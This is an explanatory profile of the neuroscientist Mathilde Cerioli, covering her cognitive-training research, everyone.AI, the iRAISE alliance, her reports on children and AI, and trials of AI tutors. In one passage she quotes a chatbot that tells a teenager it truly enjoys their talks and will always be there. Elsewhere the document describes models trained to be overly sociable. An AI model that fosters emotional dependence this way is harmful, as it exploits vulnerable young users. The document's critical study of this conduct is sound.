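# Mathilde Cerioli: from cognitive neuroscience to chief scientist of everyone.AI

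## Training in Montreal and early work with children and parents

Mathilde Cerioli is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects children and teenagers. She is chief scientist and cofounder of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI's effects on people up to age 25. Before she focused on AI, she worked with children as a clinician, studied whether games can strengthen adolescents' thinking, and then cofounded a venture for parents.

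Child psychology is useful in designing chatbots. A team building one has to decide how warm it should sound, how readily it should agree, and whether a fourteen-year-old who asks for help should get an answer or a hint. Sensible choices depend on what fourteen-year-olds are still learning, which most software teams have no particular reason to know. Cerioli explained her move from child psychology to AI in a podcast interview, Pixel Parenting's *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026). She said she had long wanted to understand how children's surroundings shape who they become, and that generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request) had changed those surroundings by giving new tools to both children and the people around them.

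Cerioli publishes as Mathilde Neugnot-Cerioli and also goes by Mathilde Cerioli professionally, according to a footnote on the first page of her report on teenagers and chatbots, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026). Her psychology papers from before the AI work also appear under the longer name, so a search for "Mathilde Cerioli" can easily miss them.

Cerioli holds a PhD in cognitive neuroscience from the University of Montreal, with a focus on cognitive training for adolescents, according to the description of an undated podcast episode, *Children's Development, Age-Appropriate Technology and AI Ethics*. A speaker biography also lists a master's degree in psychology. Guests usually supply the information for such texts, so several that agree are not much stronger evidence than one. The evidence for her papers is stronger, since journals and library catalogues record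 them. The biographies give no title, year or supervisor for her thesis, and no place or dates for her clinical work.

### Cognitive training and transfer

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how the brain produces abilities such as attention, memory, language and reasoning. Child neuropsychology is a related clinical field. A child neuropsychologist typically gives standard tests to children with problems such as a head injury or failing at school for no obvious reason. The clinician compares each child's scores with those of other children the same age to see which abilities are weak and which are intact, then advises the family and the school.

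Cognitive training is one attempt to fix the problems that this kind of testing identifies. It consists of repeated practice on tasks meant to strengthen an ability such as attention or working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The idea, similar to that behind physical exercise, is that if working memory limits how well a person reasons, enlarging it should improve reasoning in general.

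Almost everyone gets better at a task by practising it. The dispute is about transfer, meaning improvement on things the person did not practise. A girl who spends two months memorising the order in which squares light up on a screen will probably get good at that. She may also get better at a similar task, such as repeating strings of digits. Psychologists call this near transfer. Her parents want her to follow a teacher's three-part instruction or finish her homework without losing track. That would be far transfer, which is much harder to demonstrate.

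Researchers usually measure something in between, a score on an intelligence test. This is a reasonable compromise because the tests have known properties and the scores are related to school performance. But a score can rise after training for reasons other than better reasoning, such as learning tricks that suit that kind of puzzle or having taken the test before.

### The 2017 study of game training

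Cerioli approached this problem through ordinary games. She told Pixel Parenting that her thesis examined how video games or board games could improve children's cognitive functioning. In 2015 she published a systematic review, *The use of games in paediatric cognitive intervention*, with Charlotte Gagner and Miriam Beauchamp. The three researchers followed it with an experiment that closely matches her description of the thesis, though no public record connects the two.

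In *Training of fluid and crystallized intelligence* (2017), Neugnot-Cerioli, Gagner and Beauchamp tried to train two broad abilities separately in 34 adolescents with below-average IQs. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a row of shapes. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has already learned and can use, especially vocabulary. Twelve adolescents played games chosen to exercise fluid intelligence, twelve played games chosen for crystallized intelligence, and ten formed a control group. Training took place for an hour on two days a week over eight weeks, for a total of up to sixteen hours.

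The games were commercial products, so if they work, a school or family can use them without buying a clinical programme. A teenager who struggles in class may also be more willing to play a game than to do another exercise.

The researchers tested the adolescents with standard instruments before and after the eight weeks. They measured crystallized intelligence with the Wechsler scales for children, the most familiar IQ test, and fluid intelligence with the Test of Nonverbal Intelligence, which uses abstract figures so that weak language skills do not lower the score. The adolescents who played the fluid games improved on fluid intelligence, while those who played the crystallized games improved on both. Neugnot-Cerioli and colleagues concluded that training with commercial games can raise intellectual functioning in people with below-average IQ, and that functioning at this level may be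 "more susceptible to remediation than previously thought".

The control group was essential because scores rise even without training. People remember something of a test they have taken before. A group picked for low scores also includes some people who were having a bad day, so its average tends to rise on a second try. If researchers pick a group because it averages 80 on a test with a reliability of 0.9, they should expect about 82 next time from this effect alone. The training should therefore be judged by whether the trained adolescents gained more than the controls did.

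Comparing the two trained groups provides a second check. Both got sixteen hours of games and adult attention, and presumably both expected some benefit. If those things alone raised scores, both groups should have improved on every test. Crystallized intelligence rose only in the group that trained it, so that gain looks specific to the games. The gain in fluid intelligence is harder to interpret because it also appeared in the group that trained crystallized intelligence. The results fit two explanations. The crystallized games may have required more reasoning than intended, or some general effect, such as greater confidence with puzzles, may have raised both groups' scores on that test.

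### What other researchers have found

The size of the study is the larger worry, as other research helps to show. In *Effectiveness of Digital Game-Based Trainings in Children With Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Ren and Wu (2023) pooled 29 randomized controlled trials from January 2000 to September 2021. Children who trained with digital games did better on cognitive measures than controls, with an average Hedges' g of 0.36. Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. An effect of this size would place the average trained child at about the 64th percentile of the untrained group. The results varied significantly with features of the games.

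These were children with neurodevelopmental disorders, so the figure does not apply directly to adolescents with below-average IQ. If the true benefit for Cerioli's participants was about that large, a simple comparison of twelve trained adolescents with ten controls would reach statistical significance only about one time in eight. Accounting for each participant's starting score would help, perhaps raising the chance to one in four if first and second scores are closely related. Detecting such an effect four times out of five with the simple comparison would require roughly 120 people in each group.

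Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find. With groups of twelve and ten, that simple comparison becomes significant only when the observed gap reaches about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the average in the pooled trials. These weaknesses don't make the 2017 result wrong, but it is best read as a reason to run a larger trial.

In *Adaptive n-back training does not improve fluid intelligence*, Colom, Román and colleagues studied a popular exercise in which a person watches a stream of items and says whether the current one matches the item a set number of steps back. The exercise gets harder as the person improves. Earlier studies had reported higher scores on individual ability tests after this training. But any one test measures both a general ability and a knack for its own kind of puzzle, so Colom and his coauthors used several different tests each for fluid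 intelligence, crystallized intelligence, working memory and attention. If an ability had grown, scores should have risen across all the tests that draw on it. They concluded that fluid intelligence had not grown. One coauthor, Susanne Jaeggi, had led the 2008 paper *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, so the negative finding did not come only from people who had always doubted the idea.

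The 2017 study used only one test of fluid intelligence, so its results cannot distinguish better reasoning from more skill at that test's figure puzzles.

The study closest to Cerioli's work, De Jong and Smit's *A Beneficial Effect of a Cogmed Working Memory Training on Intelligence*, had an odder result. It also involved adolescents with below-average IQs, who in this case were at risk of dropping out of school. De Jong and Smit expected Cogmed, a commercial working memory programme, to raise intelligence by increasing working memory capacity. The adolescents' intelligence scores improved, but their working memory capacity did not. This is an encouraging sign that such teenagers can gain from training, but it casts doubt on the theory, because the increase that was supposed to raise intelligence seems to have been missing. The adolescents may instead have learned to persist with hard problems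 or to approach a test more calmly, which would be useful even though it wasn't the aim of the training.

It seems that training can raise test scores, at least modestly, in young people who start with low scores, and that nobody has firmly established why. The 2017 study measured test performance, so it does not show whether the gains extend to the classroom.

### From the clinic to parents

Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that she had worked as a clinician with children, mainly in neuropsychology. According to the programme's notes, she began her career as a child neuropsychologist. Neither account includes how many children she saw or what difficulties they had.

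Her comments on AI seem to reflect that background. Asked about stuffed toys with a chatbot inside, she started with what children aged roughly four to eight are supposed to be learning. Much of it is social: empathy, taking turns, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking. Children practise these skills with other people, who object to bad treatment. A talking toy has no mind to work out, and a child who dislikes what it says can shake it or change the subject. She advised parents to be extremely cautious with such toys for now, but allowed that good versions might be possible.

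In Montreal, Cerioli studied whether extra practice strengthens a cognitive ability. She now worries that AI could leave children weak in some abilities by reducing how much they practice them. Even if extra practice helps, it doesn't follow that this reduction does harm. A child who talks to a toy for half an hour a day may still get plenty of practice with siblings and classmates. Unlike some warnings about children and technology, her claim is specific enough to test, but only a study that followed such children over time could show whether they had lost anything.

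Cerioli's comments in the same interview also bear on transfer, the question in cognitive training of whether a skill lasts once the tool is taken away. She described a teenager who is stuck in a social situation, asks a chatbot for three things to try, and then tries them. She thought this could support growth, but was more worried about teenagers who run every text message past a chatbot before sending it. The teenager who asks for suggestions still has to use them on real people and finds out whether they work. Teenagers who check every message may never learn to manage alone.

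After a few years of neuroscience research in Montreal, and before her work on AI, Cerioli cofounded Fly Little Dragon to connect parents with experts in children's development and learning, according to the podcast description for *Children's Development, Age-Appropriate Technology and AI Ethics*. That description is the only source for the venture, and it doesn't include a founding date, the names of other founders or the number of families who used the service. Fly Little Dragon was for parents who wanted to talk to an expert, whereas a neuropsychologist sees one child at a time, usually after something has gone wrong, and research papers mostly reach other researchers. Everyone.AI was her second venture, according to the same description.

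## Joining AI work: everyone.AI and the iRAISE alliance

Cerioli was working on AI by early 2024. The Wide Walls podcast introduced her as chief scientist of everyone.AI in *Children's Development, Age-Appropriate Technology and AI Ethics*, which its episode list dates to 20 March 2024. She probably started a few months earlier. In OpenAI's Paris panel discussion, *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026), she recalled early conversations with experts about two and a half years before, which would be around the end of 2023. She also told Pixel Parenting that she had spent the past few years getting to know AI ethics.

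She had asked those experts what the technology would do to young people. For teenagers, she said, they repeatedly raised emotional reliance, meaning that teenagers would turn to an AI system for comfort or approval so much that it displaced other people. At the time, parents and teachers mostly worried about cheating on homework, and surveys didn't cover companionship. The experts had little direct evidence on children and AI, so they reasoned from what they knew about attachment, the adolescent brain and parasocial relationships, in which one side feels a social bond and the other returns nothing.

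Cerioli uses this story to argue that companies should bring in researchers before a product spreads. It would be a good argument if the forecast had been as clear as she remembers, but people tend to remember the predictions that came true. everyone.AI's May 2024 report is a better record of what the experts expected.

### The nonprofit

everyone.AI aims to anticipate the risks and opportunities that AI presents for children's development, and to educate people about them, according to Benevity's *everyone.AI INC*, an entry on a platform for charitable giving. It addresses regulators, companies, and parents and educators. Its training programmes also cover phones, social media and video games.

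The organisation covers people up to 25 because their brains are still developing, according to its profile in the Paris Peace Forum's *Beneficial AI for Children* (2025). Brain development does continue into the twenties, though the cutoff at 25 is a convention. In practice, much of the work is about people under 18.

Gregory Renard, an AI expert, is president of everyone.AI's board, according to Benevity. Anne-Sophie Seret is executive director, according to *Anne-Sophie Seret*, a speaker biography from WISE, an education organisation in Qatar. The Org's business directory entry, *Anne-Sophie Seret*, also lists her as a cofounder of everyone.AI and as founder and chief executive of Fly Little Dragon, the parents' venture that Cerioli cofounded. So Seret and Cerioli had probably worked together before everyone.AI existed.

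Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, recalled on the OpenAI panel that she met Cerioli and her colleagues in San Francisco just after she became the minister responsible for AI in September 2024. She remembered a group of French people pushing hard on an issue and looking "so lonely" in the middle of the city.

everyone.AI's public profiles give no founding date or place of registration, although the "Inc" in its name suggests an American corporation. They also name no funders, and no source says whether AI companies pay for any of its work. The profile on the Paris Peace Forum site mentions partnerships with leading technology companies, but a partnership can mean money, data, staff time or a seat at a meeting. If everyone.AI is an American charity, its tax returns may not settle the question, since the public versions usually show how much came in without naming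 the donors.

### Cerioli's post

Her titles vary, but they seem to describe one job. Seton Hall Law School's speaker biography, *Mathilde Cerioli*, uses "Chief Scientist" in the heading and "Chief Scientific Officer" in the text. The OECD's event biography, also titled *Mathilde Cerioli*, lists her as a cofounder as well. She is also chief scientist of iRAISE, the alliance that everyone.AI runs with the Paris Peace Forum, according to the Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

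Most of the visible work consists of reports and talks about them. After the 2024 report, iRAISE released *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* in New Delhi during India's AI summit in early 2026. A third report, *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*, followed in June 2026. Cerioli led it with Daniel Hipp of the nonprofit Children and Screens, in response to the French government's call for scientific contributions to its G7 presidency. everyone.AI has at least some research staff besides Cerioli, since TLC Lab, a research group that contributed to the mapping, mentions a colleague who works part-time at everyone.AI.

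Cerioli said on the OpenAI panel that 50 experts had endorsed the mapping. It recommends dividing children into at least four age bands, with limits at 3, 6, 13 and 18. AI policies usually treat everyone under 18 alike or, at best, separate out those under 13. Cerioli said she would watch *Jurassic Park* with a thirteen-year-old but not with a three-year-old, and she thinks AI products need the same distinctions in how they behave as well as in what they show.

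Some of the figures used to promote the mapping are hard to reconcile. The Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that half of Americans aged 15 to 17 had used a generative AI app by 2025, but also that nearly three in four American teenagers use generative AI for advice, emotional support or sensitive questions. Together, these figures would mean that more teenagers confide in the software than use it at all. Presumably they come from surveys that defined use differently. The same list includes a far lower figure of 13.1% for Americans aged 12 to 21 who use generative AI for mental health advice. Cerioli usually says that about half of teenagers use it for emotional support or companionship. Her figure is within the range of these estimates, but they vary widely and clearly depend on what the surveyors ask.

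She also speaks to policymakers and parents. The OECD biography comes from one policy event, and the Paris panel, held shortly before the G7 summit of June 2026, was another. She discussed the addictive side of AI and the importance of face-to-face contact for an audience of parents in *A.I.'s Impact on Children*, a December 2024 episode of Scrolling 2 Death. She and Seret also gave a talk at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that covered why children become attached to machines, among other topics. The French parenting podcast Génération Parents later broadcast it as *Intelligence artificielle*.

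Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that teenagers should ask whether they are running with AI or AI is running for them. Someone training for a first 5 km race might ask a friend to come along when motivation is low, but asking the friend to run the distance instead would build no muscle. Similarly, a student can use a chatbot to find the weak part of an essay or have it write the essay.

She also advises parents against shaming a child who confides in a chatbot, because a child who expects to be judged will probably keep quiet. One anecdote illustrates this. After a conference, a young woman told Cerioli that she had spent 20 hours of a weekend talking to an AI companion (a chatbot used as a friend, confidant or partner), then stopped completely and grieved for the relationship without daring to tell anyone.

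### From Beneficial AI for Children to iRAISE

The Paris Peace Forum, a platform that brings governments, companies and civil society together on international problems, announced the coalition at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. It leads the coalition jointly with everyone.AI. The announcement from the Paris Peace Forum (2025) listed these founding participants:

- Seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Plug and Play, Vivendi and EvidenceB.
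- Nine governments: France, Denmark, Norway, Chile, Mexico, Bulgaria, Senegal, Togo and Iceland.
- About twenty NGOs and foundations, among them Common Sense Media, the British children's charity NSPCC and the children's rights group 5Rights.

UNICEF and UNESCO were "closely associated" with the work but were not members. The announcement also named eight experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the media researcher Sonia Livingstone. Two of them, Cerioli and Renard, came from everyone.AI.

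The coalition began as Beneficial AI for Children and is now called iRAISE, short for International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every Child. Two Paris Peace Forum pages provide good evidence of the name change. *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* carries the coalition's call to action and the same list of participants as the 2025 announcement. The Forum wrote in March 2026, in *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, that it had launched iRAISE with everyone.AI a year earlier. Some biographies of Cerioli still use the old name.

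The number of governments in iRAISE has grown from the original nine. The Seton Hall biography gives the total as 11. An unofficial copy of the iRAISE home page lists 12, with Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Uruguay added, and also lists Microsoft among the companies.

Members sign up to principles that include child safety, privacy, transparency, and design that suits a child's stage of development. Their shared aims are to write common guidelines for AI products that children use, encourage long-term studies, build a network of experts and teach people about AI. None of this is very demanding, and a company could probably sign without changing anything it sells. The call to action on the Paris Peace Forum site contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and its privacy principle allows companies to process children's data where this is necessary for "product efficacy, improvement, ethical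 research".

The alliance has since produced a tool for rating how chatbots behave with young people. Cerioli explained on the OpenAI panel that more than 20 experts had helped identify 15 behaviours to rate. Some make an AI seem human, some concern how it talks, and others concern the kind of relationship it invites. The experts then set the point at which each behaviour goes from appropriate to high risk. Simply banning these behaviours would not work, because the right amount depends on the situation. A tutoring program should ask a child what was unclear in a lesson, but taking the same initiative may be unwelcome when a child is in distress.

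By mid-2026 iRAISE had become part of France's diplomacy on AI. Its event in Paris on 15 June, held under the label of the G7 presidency, featured the mapping report and a manifesto by 95 young people from around the world. The Paris Peace Forum expected OpenAI, Apple, Google and Orange to attend, along with officials from seven countries besides France. Cerioli announced an autumn workshop on independent thinking, following one on emotional reliance in 2025. The Forum also planned sessions on AI and children at its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November.

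iRAISE is easy to confuse with the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, a government-led coalition with a similar purpose. France, Spain and Kenya launched it in July 2026, and it had 18 member states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026).

### Working with the companies

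The case for including AI companies is that they can change the products. Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that language models learn from human writing, which is full of relationships. Developers then ask people to compare answers and train the model on their preferences, which tend to favor answers that sound warm and social. Parents can set limits at home, but they can't alter that training. If a researcher persuades one large developer to reward a plainer tone for teenagers, the change reaches millions of them at once.

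iRAISE is developing ratings for chatbots while some of the largest chatbot makers are members, so the companies could influence the people who are supposed to judge them. Cerioli is chief scientist of both the alliance and the nonprofit that helps to run it. Even without any payment, she has reason to keep the companies as members, because the alliance loses much of its purpose if they leave. Membership also gives the companies good publicity, whether or not their products improve.

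Cerioli's public behaviour offers a little evidence. On an OpenAI panel with the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, she read out a chatbot's reply to a teenager who had called it a best friend. The reply properly began with a reminder that an AI cannot experience friendship as humans do, but then said that the system truly enjoyed their talks and would always be there. She argued that such disclaimers achieve little if the model then acts like a friend. This was real criticism, and she made it on a company's own platform. But she also said that she no longer knew which model had written the reply and that they all do much the same, so no company had to answer for it.

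Nobody seems to have published a criticism of everyone.AI's ties to the industry, and Cerioli has not published a defence of them. The closest thing to such a debate is a disagreement about what is wrong. Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that developers did not necessarily intend their models to be so sociable, and she attributed much of the problem to a lack of knowledge about the long-term risks. In July 2026 a group of organisations including Amnesty International blamed commercial incentives and failures of governance in a joint statement to governments. Save the Children reported that they want companies to have systems that affect children certified in advance as meeting safety requirements. 5Rights, which coordinated the statement, was a founding signatory of everyone.AI's call to action, so at least one of the alliance's early supporters thinks governments need to go well beyond voluntary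 principles.

Expert advice should help a good deal if companies make chatbots too friendly because they don't understand adolescents. But if they do it to keep users coming back, they may welcome the advice and ignore the expensive parts. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and more so for apps built specifically for companionship. Cerioli doesn't rely on companies' goodwill alone. She complained to Pixel Parenting that an AI toy can go on sale as long as children can't choke on it, and called this insufficient.

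On the panel, Chappaz said she wanted companies to give researchers more support, which could leave researchers more dependent on those companies if it came as money. She also wanted scientists to have access to data on how people use AI, and pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires large online platforms to open some data to researchers. A similar legal right would let researchers study an AI product without its maker's approval. everyone.AI could also name its funders and publish the alliance's ratings for each model, including any poor results for members.

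## The 2024 report: a literature review and expert consultation

Cerioli's first major work on AI appeared in May 2024, eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT. In *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era*, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty (2024) tried to predict how AI would affect children's development before anyone could measure the effects. They interviewed experts about where the technology was heading and reviewed research on how children develop and how television, video games and social media affect them.

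### The experts and their forecasts

The report is inconsistent about how many experts took part, with 15 in the abstract, 16 in the body and 14 named in the appendix. The interviews averaged 105.4 minutes and totaled 14 hours and 3 minutes. That works out to eight conversations, so perhaps the experts mostly spoke in pairs.

Nine of the 14 named experts worked in AI, technology or product development. They included Louis Monier, founder of the early search engine AltaVista, and Gregory Renard, who was also everyone.AI's board president. The five child development experts included a senior director at Sesame Workshop and a product design leader at Udemy, an online course company. None of the 14 has a neuroscience title, although the abstract lists neuroscience among their fields. Nine of the 14, including Renard, also reviewed the report, so their agreement with it is weak confirmation.

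The AI experts expected the technology to spread quickly through children's entertainment, education and conversations with chatbots. They were broadly right about education and chatbots, but the forecasts have no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them properly.

The report contains the warning about emotional reliance that Cerioli later remembered hearing from experts. It mentions unhealthy emotional dependencies and suggests limiting what AI companions can do with children. But it bases the warning on published studies, mostly of adults, and gives it no more prominence than short-sightedness, lost sleep or virtual reality headsets. A reader in 2024 would not have picked it out as the main concern.

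### From brain development to displacement

The argument starts with how the brain grows. Connections between nerve cells multiply in early childhood and peak at around age three. The brain then removes little-used connections and insulates others so that signals travel faster. Parts of this process continue until about age 25, and experience influences the result throughout.

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty distinguish two ways in which abilities depend on experience. "Experience-expectant" abilities, such as sight, need something that nearly every child gets. A baby born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, receives little visual input. If this lasts through the first few months, some problems with visual processing can persist even after surgery restores sight. "Experience-dependent" abilities, such as playing the violin or speaking a second language, come from experiences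 that vary from one child to another.

Timing matters because of sensitive periods, when the brain is especially receptive to certain experiences. Among children raised in orphanages with little social contact, those who moved to a richer environment before the age of two later had higher IQ scores than those who did not. Some sensitive periods last much longer. People who start a second language after about 17 can still learn it, but are unlikely to reach native fluency.

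The last step is displacement, in which time with a device replaces other activities, such as playing outside or talking with a parent. If the child needed the lost activity to develop an ability, they may be worse off even if nothing on the screen was harmful. AI could equally help by providing useful practice that the child would not otherwise get.

Each step of the argument is reasonable, but the most striking examples involve extreme deprivation. A baby with untreated cataracts sees very little, while a toddler whose family owns a voice assistant still hears people talking all day. The cataract and orphanage cases show that children need some minimum of sight and care, but not how close an ordinary child with AI at home comes to falling below it.

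The two researchers expect much of AI's influence to be on experience-dependent abilities, where the harm is easier to imagine. A child who writes less will probably write less well. But that loss is also easier to repair, since people can learn to write better at 20. The harm also depends on what AI replaces. A talking cartoon that replaces an ordinary one does a four-year-old very little harm, and may be an improvement.

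### Benefits and risks by age

The report groups its evidence by type of technology. Rearranged by age, its main points are as follows.

| Approximate age | Possible benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | Few. Two-year-olds copied a robot's actions if it first made eye contact | Children this young learn little from screens and depend on caregivers who respond to them |
| 3 to 5 | Spoken answers for children who can't read yet; vocabulary from characters that ask questions | Copying a robot's pointless actions; less handling of real objects; confusing fantasy with reality |
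| 6 to 11 | Quick feedback; games and lessons that adjust their difficulty | Trusting machines too much; giving away private information; working for points instead of to learn |
| 12 and over | Supportive communities online; more personal help at school | Lost sleep, distraction, and difficulty resisting quick rewards |

Throughout the report, the researchers describe children with disabilities as likely to benefit, for instance from software that recognises speech or describes images. They also warn that some may be more vulnerable, such as teenagers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who are more prone to problematic gaming.

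Much of the evidence for the risks comes from studies of older media. In one long-term study that Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty cite, each extra hour of television at age two was associated with 7% less classroom engagement and 6% lower maths proficiency in fourth grade. Television may not have caused all of these differences, since families that leave it on may differ in many other ways. Unlike conversational AI, television also cannot answer a child's questions. In some of the few studies of AI itself, young viewers learned and remembered more when a television character used conversational AI to talk with them.

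Cerioli and Muss Laurenty call their literature review "comprehensive" in the abstract, but say in the limitations section that it was not systematic. In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance, which makes it harder to favour convenient papers. Cerioli knew the method well from her 2015 review of games, but a looser review was a defensible choice for such a broad subject. She and Muss Laurenty also acknowledge that they interviewed a modest number of experts and did not select them at random.

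Researchers can use a literature review and expert consultation to identify plausible mechanisms and questions worth testing, such as whether preschoolers with a voice assistant ask their parents fewer questions, but they cannot use these methods to measure how AI affects children.

### Recommendations

The recommendations go further than the evidence supports, though many would make sense even if the risks turned out to be small. The report recommends that governments test digital products for children as strictly as physical ones, adapt the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act to children, and raise the age threshold in data collection rules from 13 to 15. It recommends that companies switch parental controls on by default and judge educational software by what children learn instead of how long they use it. It also proposes an international expert body modelled on the climate panel,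 the IPCC.

Some of the report's proposals are in tension. One would have developers take responsibility for ethical AI "rather than relying on regulators", perhaps through a professional oath, and the report cites a paper by Renard on the idea. An oath would require little of companies, while mandatory safety testing could delay or stop a product.

The report's most useful recommendation is that companies claiming educational benefits should prove them in randomized controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to receive the product or not. Several research teams have since run such trials.

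### Effort and critical thinking

Cerioli put more emphasis on effort in *Brains, Bias, and Bedtime*, a 2025 interview for Women talkin' 'bout AI. According to the programme's notes, the conversation covered why learning should be hard, why nobody can outsource the development of critical thinking, and why some educational technology does more harm than good. The 2024 report also criticises such technology, mainly because apps use points and badges to hold children's attention. It contains little about students who let AI do their thinking.

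In the report, displacement mostly means lost time, such as when a child looks at a screen instead of playing outside. But a chatbot can also displace practice. A student who has one write an essay may spend the whole evening on homework and still miss the practice of deciding what to argue, which limits on screen time would not prevent.

The notes add that younger children don't need a bedtime podcast in an AI copy of a parent's voice. A possible reason, from the 2024 report, is that very young children learn best from someone who responds to what they do. A parent reading aloud can stop when the child points at the picture of the dog, but a recording can't. A future version might respond too, and the objection would then have to rest on what the child gets from the parent's presence.

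### What trials of AI tutors have found

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty argued that AI would improve learning only if developers built sound teaching methods into it. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, first circulated in 2024, supports this claim. According to the summary in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), high school students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

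The 2026 trials are harder to reconcile with the claim. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reported the best school result, from a trial of 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.49 standard deviations.

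Gemini worked as a careful designer would want, asking guiding questions in 76% of its messages and giving direct solutions in 2%. But teachers also introduced each lesson, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The comparison classes had their usual lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of how teachers used it. Google & Fab AI acknowledge this and call the teachers' contribution essential. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

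Students who started ahead gained the most. If the reported trend holds across the range, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who was one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A tutor that produced this pattern would raise the average while leaving struggling students further behind their classmates.

Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades used the Khan Academy practice site with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other research would predict from the practice site alone. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for keen students, but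 "most students don't use it that way."

Khanmigo had the kind of design Cerioli's argument favours, but it made little difference because students could ignore it. Requiring some use might help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, an AI maths site. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used the site less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so those who used it more may simply have been more motivated.

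The worst result came from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a study by Liu, Sweet and colleagues of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a US university. Half of the instructors added an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, final grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical evidence.

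About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. This looks like the displacement Cerioli worries about, with students asking the tutor instead of doing the course activities. This tutor had also been designed with some thought, since instructors could choose a tutoring mode and select the course materials.

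Other experiments with university students had better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised paper exams. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. AI can evidently explain things well enough to teach, so the poor results elsewhere probably have more to do with how students use it.

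*AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, reports the finding that is hardest to reconcile with Cerioli's emphasis on effort. In a study of 334 university students, some had an AI tutor from the start and others had to read on their own first. The students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. Difficulty is useful when it makes students think about the material, but some difficulty only leaves them stuck.

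Together, the tutor trials support a broader version of the design claim, in which the software matters but so do the lesson around it, the teacher's role and whether students do any thinking of their own. They don't show how much each contributes, because the trials also differed in country, age group and type of test. The youngest students were in middle school, at about 11, so the trials provide no direct evidence about toddlers and preschoolers, for whom the argument from sensitive periods is most worrying.

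## The 2026 report on teenagers and human-like chatbots

Cerioli's second major report, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), is much narrower than the first. It leaves out younger children and focuses on people aged 13 to 18 and chatbots that talk like a person. She considers how AI should treat teenagers when it can speak to them like a social partner. She is the sole author and credits 21 contributors, six of them from everyone.AI.

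### Companies, experts and a workshop

The work took about six months and began with AI companies. Their product and safety teams kept raising the same practical questions: how human a chatbot should seem, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, when it should refuse a request, whether to limit conversation length, and what it should do when a teenager mentions suicide. Starting from these questions made the answers more likely to be usable. It may also have excluded some larger questions, such as whether companies should offer these products to fourteen-year-olds at all.

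Cerioli then consulted 17 experts. Most of them study children, media or online safety, so the group knew far more about young people than the 2024 panel, which was mostly technologists. The experts encouraged her to think of wellbeing as a set of capacities, such as tolerating frustration and forming one's own judgments, and not only as the absence of mental illness.

The third step was the iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop for company staff, child-safety organisations and academics. After some talks, small groups wrote responses to realistic messages from teenagers and compared their replies. They finished by identifying where they agreed. The report gives no attendance figure or vote counts, so it is hard to know how strong the agreement was or whether anyone dissented.

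Finally, participants in a roundtable and a public panel at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025 discussed whether the ideas would work in different countries. The French government was the only one that took part. Cerioli acknowledges that this is too narrow to support a claim of global coverage, and that young people did not yet have a proper role in the method.

### Anthropomorphism and one-sided bonds

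Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Cerioli's example for Pixel Parenting was a car that won't start when its owner is late, which can feel like spite. People anthropomorphise more when they want to explain something's behaviour or when they want company. Chatbots encourage it by using language, and many also claim to have feelings. A teenager can know that a chatbot is software and still feel that someone is there.

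A bond with a chatbot is parasocial, or one-sided. Cerioli pointed out in the interview that a chatbot never comes to a teenager with a problem of its own, so the teenager never gets to be the one relied on, which can feel even better than receiving help.

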